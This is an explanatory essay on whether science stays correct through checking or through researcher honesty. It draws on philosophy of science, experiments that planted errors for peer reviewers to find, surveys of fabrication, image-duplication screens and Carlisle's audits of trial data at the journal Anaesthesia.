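# Does science stay correct through verification or through researcher honesty?

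## What does it mean for science to rest on checking or on honesty?

Scientists depend on one another's reports. A chemist uses a melting point that someone else measured, a physician prescribes a drug because other physicians ran trials of it, and neither repeats the work first. People commonly explain why this produces reliable knowledge in one of two ways. The first is that science corrects itself because other researchers examine results and expose errors and fraud, so the honesty of any single scientist matters little. The second is that hardly anyone examines most results closely enough for that, and science is reliable largely because most researchers truthfully report what they did. Sociologists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s, and the question has new practical importance now that AI systems, whose truthfulness is uncertain, also write research reports.

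Verification, or checking, is any test of a reported result by someone other than its author, from reading the paper critically to repeating the whole study. Researchers report honestly when they state what they believe they did and found, including anything that counts against their claim. Looking at a single result is the easiest way to see how much science depends on each.

### From the ward to the guideline

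In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital team tests a drug meant to prevent second heart attacks. It enrols 200 patients, gives the drug to half and a placebo to the rest, follows them for two years, and reports in a journal that fewer patients on the drug had another attack. Some years later a guideline panel recommends the drug, and doctors who have never heard of the team prescribe it.

In a hospital study, a doctor or nurse writes down each patient's name, consent and measurements. Someone with access to the hospital's files could confirm that a patient exists, but a reader of the journal cannot. The journal's reviewers can do little more, since peer review (the assessment of a manuscript by other researchers before publication) usually proceeds without the raw data. Times Higher Education's *Valuing research rectitude* repeats a remark by Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*,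 that peer review works on trust, and that if a paper reports 200 patients, reviewers and editors assume there were 200. A team that invented some of them would be committing fabrication, which means making up data or results.

In a two-year drug trial, some patients move away, stop taking their tablets or die. The paper gives the number who started and the number who finished, so a reader can check whether the figures add up. But if, before counting, the team secretly removed three patients who had heart attacks while on the drug, the published totals would still agree and no reader could detect the removal. This would be falsification, which means altering or omitting data so that the record misstates what the team found.

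Suppose that, when analysing the data, the team had planned to compare heart attacks, saw no difference, went on to try deaths, strokes, hospital admissions and patients under sixty, and wrote up the one comparison that favoured the drug. Every number in the paper would be real. This is a questionable research practice, a choice that biases results but falls short of fabrication. Biomedical researchers have generally adopted the rule that a team enters its trial in a public registry before starting, with the design and the outcomes it will count. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, uses this rule as an example of how a research community shapes the trustworthiness of its members' results. Anyone can compare the registry entry with the paper to see whether the main outcome changed, but readers have only the team's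 word for how many other comparisons it ran.

Some teams also release individual patient data, the row-by-row records behind the averages in the paper. Outsiders can then test reproducibility, which is getting the reported result again from the same data and analysis, and robustness, which is getting a similar result from the same data with a different reasonable analysis. These tests find errors in the code and conclusions that depend on one statistical choice. But they start from the data the team supplied, so a result based on carefully invented patients will still reproduce perfectly, although careless fabrication may leave traces in the numbers.

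The guideline panel can judge the trial's design and compare the trial with others. If a second team has tested the drug on new patients, the panel also has a replication, which is a test of the same claim with new data. It then relies partly on the second team's word instead of entirely on the first team's records. A doctor who follows the panel's advice relies on the panel, which relies on the trial team, whose statistician relies on whoever filled in the forms. Wilholt notes that the social organisation of a large trial is often opaque even to most of the researchers taking part. He cites the report of one heart-attack trial that names 972 investigators in an appendix.

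### Honest and wrong, dishonest and right

A report is honest if it states what its author believes, so an honest report can be false, and fabricated reports can be true nearly all the time. Wilholt gives an example, devised for a different purpose, that shows both. In it, all 80 million people in Germany take a rapid HIV test, and about 40,000 of them carry the virus. The test finds practically every carrier, but it also gives a positive result for 0.3 per cent of healthy people, or 239,880 false alarms. A sham test that always reads "negative" would be wrong only about the 40,000 carriers, so it would be right in 99.95 per cent of cases, compared with 99.70 per cent for the real test.

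Suppose a different technician is responsible for each test. The first runs every sample properly and records what she sees. She is honest and competent, but six out of seven of her positive results are wrong. The second pours the samples down the sink and writes "negative" in every row. He has fabricated every entry, yet 1,999 in every 2,000 are true. A colleague who retested a handful of his patients would very probably find no errors. But his report gives nobody a reason to believe anything, because it would have read the same if the whole country had been infected.

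Verification and honesty guard against different failures. A replication can expose a false result whether the researcher lied or used a contaminated sample, but it does not by itself show which happened. FitzGerald's *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud* argues that it is easier to confirm that data are valid than to establish whether anyone committed fraud, so institutions and journals should pursue the two inquiries separately. Honesty does not prevent or detect a contaminated sample, which takes competence or a check by someone else. The Online Ethics Center's *Truth and Trustworthiness in Research* also treats negligence and recklessness, which fall between honest error and fraud, as departures from trustworthiness. It is right to do so, because a researcher who never looks for mistakes can sincerely report many of them.

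### The case for policing

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the view that institutions keep scientists truthful. His *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) describes four norms that scientists hold binding. They should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it (universalism). They should treat findings as common property and publish them ("communism", in Merton's own quotation marks). They should be disinterested, and they should withhold belief until they have examined the evidence (organised scepticism).

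Merton discusses fraud under the norm of disinterestedness. He observed a "virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science", which some people credited to the personal qualities of scientists. He found no satisfactory evidence that science recruits people of unusual integrity. He thought a more plausible explanation was that fellow experts can verify results and do scrutinise them, so that scientists live under "rigorous policing, to a degree perhaps unparalleled in any other field". Competition for priority may well tempt scientists to cheat, but they have little opportunity to do so. Unlike physicians and lawyers, they also don't serve lay clients whose ignorance they could exploit. Merton expected more abuse where scientists bypass their peers and address laymen directly.

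Merton still gave conscience a part in keeping scientists honest. He thought that they absorb the norms and suffer when they break them, and that the institution forms this conscience and self-interest supports it. His premise that fraud is rare is weaker. He offers no count of frauds, and the record would show few if scientists were honest, if policing deterred them, or if policing missed most of their frauds. A verifiable result may also never be verified, and the possibility of a test restrains a researcher only as far as the researcher thinks someone might run one.

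*The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (Frost-Arnold, 2008) describes a group of later philosophers, including David Hull, Philip Kitcher, Alvin Goldman and Peter Railton, who accept that scientists want reputation, credit and grants but argue that they can still produce objective science if their community is well organised. Helen Longino also treats objectivity as a property of the community. She proposes that when critics with different points of view attack a hypothesis, what survives no longer reflects any one person's preferences. This is the most careful form of the idea that science corrects itself, and it works well for bias, because a rival can spot a convenient assumption in a written argument. But a critic of any outlook would have trouble objecting to the absence of the three patients missing from the heart trial, because the write-up doesn't mention them.

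### The case for character

The opposing view starts from how little any one scientist can check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of photons produced "charmed" particles. The group spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. It then split into five regional teams to analyse the pictures. One team of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of them. The analysis yielded 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Repeating the work alone would have been pointless, because better techniques would have made it obsolete long before one person could finish.

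Hardwig wrote that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment matters and "something seems fishy about it". Instead, they rely on a chain in which one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons to believe a claim. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community knows it, and no individual does.

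In 1985, John Hardwig thought bad faith was a minor problem among peers because they would detect it, but by 1991 he had changed his mind. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, explains that Hardwig's 1991 paper made the reliability of a hearer's belief depend on the speaker's character: the speaker must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Hardwig argued that better institutions could reduce this dependence but never remove it, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, cite another argument from the same paper, that penalties for fraud are often absent or ineffective and so cannot be what keeps researchers trustworthy. Rolin reports a related objection that self-interest guarantees honesty only if colleagues always detect and punish cheating, and that peer review was never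 meant to audit every stage of a study.

*The integrity of the scientific literature* (Stewart and Feder, 1987) examined over 100 articles that John Darsee wrote with 47 co-authors at the medical schools of Harvard and Emory. Darsee had fabricated much of the data for these articles. His co-authors were far closer to the work than any reviewer, but that closeness did not ensure that they checked it. One case cannot show how common such failures are.

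According to Miller and Freiman, the philosophers Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman think Hardwig exaggerated. They reply that a hearer usually has indirect evidence, such as several people reporting the same thing, the speaker's record, or experts' predictions coming true. Trust therefore need not be blind. This seems right, but it helps the policing view less than it appears to. Agreement between independent reports is a form of checking, but a speaker's good record is mostly evidence about the speaker, so anyone who relies on it is still relying on character, though with better grounds.

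In *Trust, Honesty, and the Authority of Science*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (1995) recalls the experiment that Robert Boyle called "crucial", in which the mercury in a barometer fell as it was carried up the Puy-de-Dôme in France. Boyle did not see this himself but trusted Blaise Pascal's account, and Pascal had trusted the brother-in-law who made the climb. People in seventeenth-century England trusted the word of a gentleman, whose independent means were thought to leave him no motive to lie and for whom the charge of lying could be grounds for a duel. Shapin traces a change, beginning around the 1930s, from this reliance on virtue to a reliance on vigilance, and uses Merton as a main source.

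Shapin thinks the change was a mistake. His best argument is that even a sceptic must trust some things in order to test others. A molecular biologist who doubts that HIV contains RNA and decides to test it must trust the identity of the virus sample, the purity of the reagents, the speed marked on the centrifuge and the honesty of her technicians. Shapin therefore argues that imposing suspicion throughout science would damage the trust that makes it productive. He grants that policing can control some misconduct, and he calls his thoughts on the consequences "frankly speculative".

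The argument shows that every check requires some trust, but not that checking leaves us as dependent on the original author as before. The biologist's suppliers have no stake in whether HIV contains RNA, and other laboratories use the same reagents every day. The gentleman in the story is also weak evidence that trust rests purely on virtue. People believed him partly because lying could get him nothing he wanted, which was due to his circumstances as much as his character.

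### Which errors are worth risking

Torsten Wilholt, a German philosopher of science, describes a trade-off that neither side had fully considered. An investigation can find an effect that is not there, miss one that is, or end with no answer, and any method trades these risks against one another. Wilholt points out that if researchers lowered the usual threshold for a "statistically significant" result from 0.05 to 0.01, their findings would be much more reliable but far fewer. The aim of truth does not settle which threshold is better, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

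When a guideline panel accepts a heart trial, it relies on more than the team's truthfulness. Two honest teams might classify the same doubtful episodes of chest pain differently because one worries more about missing a useful drug and the other about approving a useless one. Wilholt concludes in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) that trusting a colleague ideally includes relying on her to have the right attitude towards the consequences of her work. Shared conventions such as the 0.05 significance threshold spare readers from having to guess at each author's values. Readers can often check whether an author followed these conventions, but where none applies, they have to trust the author's judgement.

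The most recent challenge to this tradition is Edouard Machery's *Science Without Trust* (2025), in which he argues that scientists can do without trust if they merely rely on one another. A baseball manager relies on a hitter who will miss more often than not, assuming only that the man can hit and is trying to. Likewise, a scientist can assume that a colleague is able to report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to, without assuming success. This distinction is useful and greatly lowers the demand on competence, but it does not do the same for honesty. Machery himself discusses a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after some exciting early results, and later learned that the postdoc had been making the data up. The postdoc was not even trying to report on the basis of good reasons, so mere reliance still needs grounds for thinking that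 the other person means to tell the truth.

### What would tell the two positions apart

Few people hold either position in its pure form, and Rolin finds it more plausible that the two accounts supplement each other. Evidence can help show how much science relies on each. It matters how often and how deeply anyone checks results, since rare checks can work only if researchers fear them. It also matters what the checks catch, and whether they catch invented data as readily as honest mistakes. A reviewer who finds a wrong formula might still miss that all 200 patients in a study were invented.

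Cases of fraud provide the most telling evidence. If colleagues expose fabricated results before anyone builds on them, institutions can keep science correct without relying much on researchers' honesty. But if such results stand for years and are used in guidelines, checking was not what protected the literature, and the rest of it is sound in good part because researchers who could have cheated did not. A low count of known frauds cannot settle the question, because we would expect one under either view.

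## How many errors do peer reviewers catch?

Peer review is the only outside check that most journal articles get before publication, so the case that verification keeps science correct depends heavily on how well peer review works. This can't be measured from ordinary reviews, because when a reviewer reports two problems in a manuscript, nobody knows how many it contained. Medical editors have therefore tested reviewers by planting errors. They insert a known list of flaws into a sound paper or a fictitious one, send it to people who normally review for the journal, and count how many of the flaws each reviewer reports. The share that a reviewer finds is that reviewer's recall.

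### Nine major errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, analysed an experiment with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. The team took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors of method into each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent. They did worse on the five minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 per paper, as Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on*. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

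The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. A trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, because if doctors can steer the healthier patients towards a new drug, the drug will look better than it is. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted this flaw, but under 40 per cent of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warned editors particularly against expecting reviewers to notice errors concerning a study's context.

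Training helped only a little. Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a third got nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly help reviewers detect errors.

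In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) give the range as none to five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many they found. In another 1998 experiment, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious trial report to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who found about a third of its major errors. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that its conclusions did not follow from its results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by AI systems, reports that in controlled trials, human reviewers find between a quarter and a third of errors.

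Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who reviewed for the *BMJ*, thinks such counts are unfair. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls receiving a paper with eight planted errors (Greenhalgh and Wells). She told the editors that it had fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely, but they never asked her to. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, replied there that she had no evidence that many others had done the same, and that the journal had run similar studies more than once.

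Some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper, as Greenhalgh suggests and Schroter and colleagues concede. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because about a third of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first of the three *BMJ* papers and so had no such reason to stop. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

The setting was artificial in other ways, though not all of them make reviewers look worse than they are. The reviewers in the large *BMJ* trial knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them lazier or more careful. Godlee's team included a group who did not know, and found no significant difference. Only 48 per cent of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues assessed joined the trial. Those who dropped out after one paper had found fewer major errors in it (2.11) than those who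 stayed (2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group of reviewers.

### Welcome results and famous names

How closely reviewers check a paper also depends on what it concludes. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial that Emerson and colleagues published in 2010. They gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report with identical methods sections. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-effect version and 0.41 in the positive one, and they rated the positive version's methods higher. About 97 per cent recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80 per cent for the other.

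Reputation affects the verdict too. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports an experiment in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal read a manuscript with five subtle errors. When they could see that the authors were prestigious, 87 per cent recommended acceptance, against 68 per cent when the names were hidden. The number of errors they found did not differ, so the extra approval came from trust in the authors. That trust may be reasonable, but it means that a favourable review partly reflects the authors' standing.

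### What several reviewers find together

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, which ought to catch more errors. If each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the errors and their misses are independent, the chance that three reviewers all miss a given error is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so together they would find about 66 per cent of the errors. Ten reviewers would find about 97 per cent.

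The true figure is lower, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of three conspicuous errors and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of six obscure ones. A single reviewer still finds 2.7 of the nine errors on average, or 30 per cent. But three reviewers together find 97 per cent of the conspicuous errors and only 27 per cent of the obscure ones, or about 51 per cent overall. Ten reviewers find just 77 per cent. If every reviewer finds exactly the same errors, extra reviewers add nothing. AI reviewers can have the same weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared mistakes made it equivalent to about two independent votes.

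Reviewers often disagree about whether a journal should publish a paper, but this doesn't show that they miss different errors. Two reviewers can notice and miss the same faults, yet disagree about how much the ones they noticed matter.

Reviewers rarely take on some tasks at all. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) examined 119 real trial manuscripts from 24 journals, with no planted errors. Pairs of experienced researchers first established which manuscripts left out important information, such as how the trial assigned patients or what harms occurred, and which had switched the primary outcome, meaning that the main outcome in the manuscript differed from the one the team had registered. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the journals' own reviews with the work of 119 early-career researchers who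 had never reviewed a trial. Each newcomer took a short online course and checked one manuscript using a checklist tool called COBPeer.

The newcomers found 86 per cent of the incompletely reported items, and the journals' reviewers found 20 per cent. The newcomers caught 61 per cent of the 36 manuscripts with a switched outcome, and the reviewers caught 11 per cent, or four manuscripts. The reviewers did worse even though the study pooled the comments of an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript and compared them with those of a single newcomer.

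The newcomers wrongly reported a switch in 23 per cent of the manuscripts that had none, compared with 2 per cent for the usual reviewers. But across all the items, 59 per cent of the newcomers' complaints were justified, against 38 per cent of the usual reviewers'. Since 39 per cent of all items were deficient, the usual reviewers' complaints fell on deficient items about as often as random complaints would have. This comparison is a little harsh on the usual reviewers, because they were not filling in a checklist and may have had good reasons to ask for more detail on an item that was already adequate.

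Researchers sometimes switch an outcome for a sound reason and fail to mention the change, but they can also do it to hide a disappointing result. The journals' reviewers mostly did not report these switches, though checking the registry would have revealed them.

Telling reviewers to look does not seem to be enough. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals e-mailed reviewers a reminder of the ten most important and poorly reported items. Cochrane concluded from two studies of such e-mails, covering 421 manuscripts, that they probably have little or no effect on how complete the reports are. COBPeer likely had a different result because its newcomers had one job and a form that required an answer on every point, while a reminder adds one more request to a task that already has many parts.

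A reviewer with different skills is a better addition. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the randomised trials on the subject and found that adding a statistician improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. This is to be expected, because a statistician is likely to see errors that clinicians miss. But the evidence comes from 105 manuscripts at one Spanish journal.

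Evidence of this quality is scarce. Bruce and colleagues found only 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review, seven of them published since 2004. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) explains that journals must randomly assign submissions to different procedures for such trials, that consent is hard to get, and that some scientists resist being audited. Nearly all the results come from medicine, and reviewers in other fields may do better or worse.

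### The defence of peer review

A reviewer does not need to find every error to stop a bad paper. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper, but about two-thirds still correctly recommended rejection. Peer review therefore filters out bad papers better than the share of errors it catches suggests. Ordinary submissions provide some evidence of this too. In the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Carlos Campillo compares published and rejected papers at two Spanish medical journals. At one, the odds of publication were 17 times as high for high-quality papers as for low-quality ones. A small study of 12 *BMJ* articles, also presented at the Congress, concluded that peer review was effective at detecting and managing study errors when editors' work and authors' responses were counted along with the reviews.

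A paper rejected by one journal can still be published by another. Grens reports in *Fake Paper Exposes Failed Peer Review* that 157 journals accepted a badly flawed paper by an invented scientist at an invented institute. The journalist John Bohannon had written it for *Science* to test journals that charge authors to publish. Many of these journals had poor reputations, but Houghton points out that journals from Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer also accepted papers in the test.

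Review also improves the papers that journals accept. In another of the 1997 abstracts, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff counted 206 changes to seven articles between submission and publication in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Nearly half of the changes supplied missing information, 30 per cent removed surplus material, and only about 7 per cent corrected inaccuracies. Authors had often left out the limitations of their studies. The changes help readers judge a study for themselves, which makes later checking easier.

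Finally, authors who expect criticism may take more care before they submit. This benefit could be large, but no planted-error experiment can measure it because it comes before a reviewer sees the manuscript. It is a mild form of the policing Merton described. It extends only to what authors think a reviewer could notice, so it gives honest authors a reason to recheck their calculations but may also lead dishonest ones to make their numbers consistent.

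### A trial that never took place

Planted errors stand in for honest mistakes of method, which a careful reader can find in the text. Careful reading does not reveal well-made fabrication. In a 2010 experiment, Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers a made-up trial, and between 80 and 97 per cent recommended publishing it. The experimenters rightly did not count this as a failure, because reviewers have to trust that the patients exist.

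A fabricator may even get through review more easily than an honest team. Real trials lose patients and depart from their plans, and reviewers can criticise these flaws when a team reports them honestly. Someone who invents a trial can easily claim perfect randomisation and a positive result, and reviewers examine positive results less closely.

Carelessly invented data may contain numbers that contradict one another, but readers are poor at noticing even these. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial citing a test in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, finding about two each. Someone who examines the individual patient data is more likely to detect invention.

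## How much research is fabricated, and how much of that is caught?

Reviewers rarely notice convincing fabricated data, so nobody can estimate how much fraud there is by counting the cases journals know about. Researchers have instead surveyed scientists anonymously about their own conduct, searched published images for signs of manipulation, and inspected the raw data of clinical trials. Their estimates range from about 1 per cent to over 40 per cent, largely because they counted different things.

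### What scientists admit

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled earlier surveys. In the seven that asked scientists about their own conduct, an average of 1.97 per cent admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45 per cent). In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14 per cent of respondents knew of someone who had falsified results. A whole department may know of the same case, so the higher figure does not show that fraud is seven times as common as scientists admit.

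Wording affects survey answers. Fanelli found that fewer people confessed when the question contained the words "fabrication" or "falsification". *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a recent survey of 70 academics in eastern Uganda, shows how large the effect can be. Only one said yes when asked whether they had ever falsified data, but 14 admitted to something the survey classed as falsification, such as changing data before or after the analysis, or deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that affected the results. Some of the 14 may only have been correcting typing errors.

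A much larger survey covered researchers of all disciplines in the Netherlands. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) estimates from 6,813 completed questionnaires that 4.3 per cent had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2 per cent had falsified data, and 8.3 per cent had done at least one of the two. The survey used randomised response, which protects respondents by making some answers random. In a simple version, respondents privately roll a die. They answer "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, whatever the truth, and answer honestly on any other number. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the researchers know how many to expect by chance and can estimate how many people were confessing.

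The method probably makes people more candid, but careless answers can distort its estimates. If nobody had ever fabricated anything, and 5 per cent of respondents ignored the die and ticked a box at random, this version would still give an estimate of 2.5 per cent. At the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate, only about 21 per cent of researchers responded, and fabricators may have been more or less willing than others to take part. So the gap between 2 and 8 per cent is not evidence that fraud increased after 2009.

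The Dutch survey also offers evidence on whether policing or character keeps researchers honest. Researchers who rated reviewers one standard deviation more likely to detect bad practice had nearly 40 per cent lower odds of having fabricated or falsified data. A similar difference in commitment to scientific norms was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds, though this result was only just statistically significant. Merton would have expected both results. But the survey took place at a single time, so it can't show which came first. Some researchers may doubt that reviewers detect bad practice because they have already got away with inventing data.

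All these figures are shares of researchers, and the share of papers that are fabricated can be very different. Suppose 100 researchers each put their names to 50 papers over a career, with five authors on every paper, so that together they produce 1,000 papers. An admission rate of 2 per cent could mean that two of them, who never wrote a paper together, fabricated one paper each, or 0.2 per cent of the total. It could also mean that they fabricated ten each, which is 2 per cent of the total, or all 50 each, which is 10 per cent.

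### What published images show

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues Casadevall and Fang examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, which are photographs of dark bands that show which proteins a sample contains. The team found that 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent, had reused a picture to represent different experiments.

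In 230 of these papers, the authors had used the same picture twice, which can easily happen by accident when someone assembles a figure from similar files. In 356, they had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy. In the other 196, someone had altered the picture, for instance by copying a band from one place to another. Bik and colleagues considered the last two kinds more likely to be deliberate, but they could not establish anyone's intent. Just under 1 per cent of the papers screened had altered pictures, and 2.7 per cent had either altered or repositioned ones.

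Such a screen misses most ways of cheating. An author who invents a column of numbers, or passes off a photograph of an unrelated experiment, leaves no duplicate within the paper. Some duplications that look suspicious also have innocent causes. In Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018), Bik describes a follow-up at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, whose editors obtained original data from authors. Most of the papers needed only a correction, and the journal retracted about a tenth. She adds that the team trusted authors who said they had made a mistake, so even this check relied partly on researchers' honesty.

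The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4 per cent at the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* inspects the images in manuscripts before publishing them. Its low rate suggests that screening works, although some authors with doctored images may have submitted to other journals instead.

The rate can be far higher within a single field. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, set out to review treatments for the brain injury that follows one type of haemorrhage. They became suspicious because hundreds of compounds appeared to work in animals while no treatment worked in patients. Using software that compares pictures across papers, they found problems in 243 of 608 articles, or 40 per cent. In 133 articles, a picture overlapped with one in a different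 article, a problem Bik's team was not looking for. But they investigated this field because its results were implausible, so the figure is weak evidence about biology in general.

### Carlisle's spreadsheets

Inspectors with access to raw data can look for more than copied pictures. According to Fanelli, routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990 led to findings of serious misconduct against 2 per cent of clinical investigators. Journals rarely make similar checks. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, began making them in 2017 because he was worried about false data in the trials it received.

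Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual patient data for 153 of them. In these, he coloured the cells to show repeated values, plotted columns in their original order to find copied sequences, counted how often each final digit occurred, and recalculated the authors' statistics. He had only the manuscripts for the other 373 trials, which he could compare with sources such as the registered protocol and the authors' earlier papers.

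He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44 per cent) and in 6 of the 373 without (2 per cent). He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it after publication. By this standard, 40 of the trials with spreadsheets (26 per cent) and 3 of the others (1 per cent) were zombies.

The trials with raw data differed from the others from the start, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent does not show that raw data make an editor about twenty times as likely to find false data. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something had made him suspicious, such as earlier false data from the same authors or institute, copied text, or groups of patients that were improbably alike. He obtained spreadsheets for only 16 of 314 trials this way. After that, the journal routinely asked for data from seven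 countries that submitted many trials: Egypt, China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also asked for the data of any trial it had provisionally accepted. The 44 per cent therefore comes from a group chosen partly on suspicion, while the 2 per cent comes from trials in which Carlisle could not have seen most kinds of false data.

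A fairer comparison is between all the trials submitted before the change of policy and all those submitted after it. Carlisle judged 8 of the 314 earlier trials (3 per cent) fatally flawed, and 35 of the 212 later ones (17 per cent), when he had data for about two-thirds of them. The quality of submissions is unlikely to have fallen so sharply in a single month. Carlisle may have become more skilled or more suspicious, but most of the increase probably comes from trials whose flaws he could not have detected before.

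Carlisle counted impossible values, incorrect calculations and duplicated rows as false data whether or not the authors knew about them, so "false" does not necessarily mean fraudulent. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors. Carlisle's breakdown by country suggests how much the distinction matters. After March 2019, spreadsheets from outside the seven countries contained false data about as often as those from within them (12 of 29), but he judged only one of the 29 fatally flawed. Even a "zombie" could result from incompetence instead of lying. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes the 26 per cent as "entirely fabricated", which Carlisle did not claim.

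The judgements were also one man's opinion. Carlisle acknowledges that he was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had already sent him a zombie, and that he may have been biased against some countries. He also missed cases. He didn't notice repeated sequences in one paper's spreadsheet until the fourth revision, and the authors blamed them on a medical student who had made up the data. He edited another trial through five revisions, and the journal published it before he saw the spreadsheet, in which someone had copied whole blocks of patients.

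In an editorial published with the study, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) rightly points out that Carlisle could catch only clumsy manipulators and that no second assessor tested his judgements. The number in the title is much less secure, because Ioannidis applied the rates for the seven countries to all the trials registered there. His rate for Egypt rests on seven trials, all of them false, and his rate for Iran on four. Trials sent to one anaesthesia journal also may not resemble a country's trials in general.

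Bramley and colleagues later studied 209 of the trials from the second period, keeping Carlisle's classifications. All 35 that he had judged fatally flawed had come with patient data. These trials tended to have fewer authors, and none involved more than one hospital, but nothing in the manuscripts reliably distinguished them from the others. A standard tool for grading trial design did not pick them out either, rating 34 per cent of them as at high risk of bias, against 44 per cent of the trials with lesser problems.

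The journal eventually asked everyone for data. In *Ask, and it shall be given you*, Bramley (2024) followed 68 trials that *Anaesthesia* sent for peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. Researchers supplied patient data for 59. Six groups (9 per cent) reported errors in their own manuscripts as soon as the journal asked for data, before anyone had pointed one out. One group withdrew its paper without sending data, for unknown reasons. Bramley did not test the spreadsheets for fabrication, so his study provides no new rate to compare with Carlisle's, but it shows that a request for data can prompt honest authors to recheck their work.

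### Trials that fail a trustworthiness screen

Most trials are published without patient data, so people who compile medical evidence have begun to screen them in other ways. Using a checklist developed by Mol and colleagues, they check, among other things, whether the team registered the trial in advance, whether it could have recruited patients as quickly as it reported, whether implausibly few patients dropped out, and whether the groups were too similar at the start.

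Such screens exclude many trials. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) cites an assessment of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, in which 95 (25 per cent) merited exclusion. Removing them changed the conclusions or implications of six reviews in important ways. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45 per cent of otherwise eligible trials.

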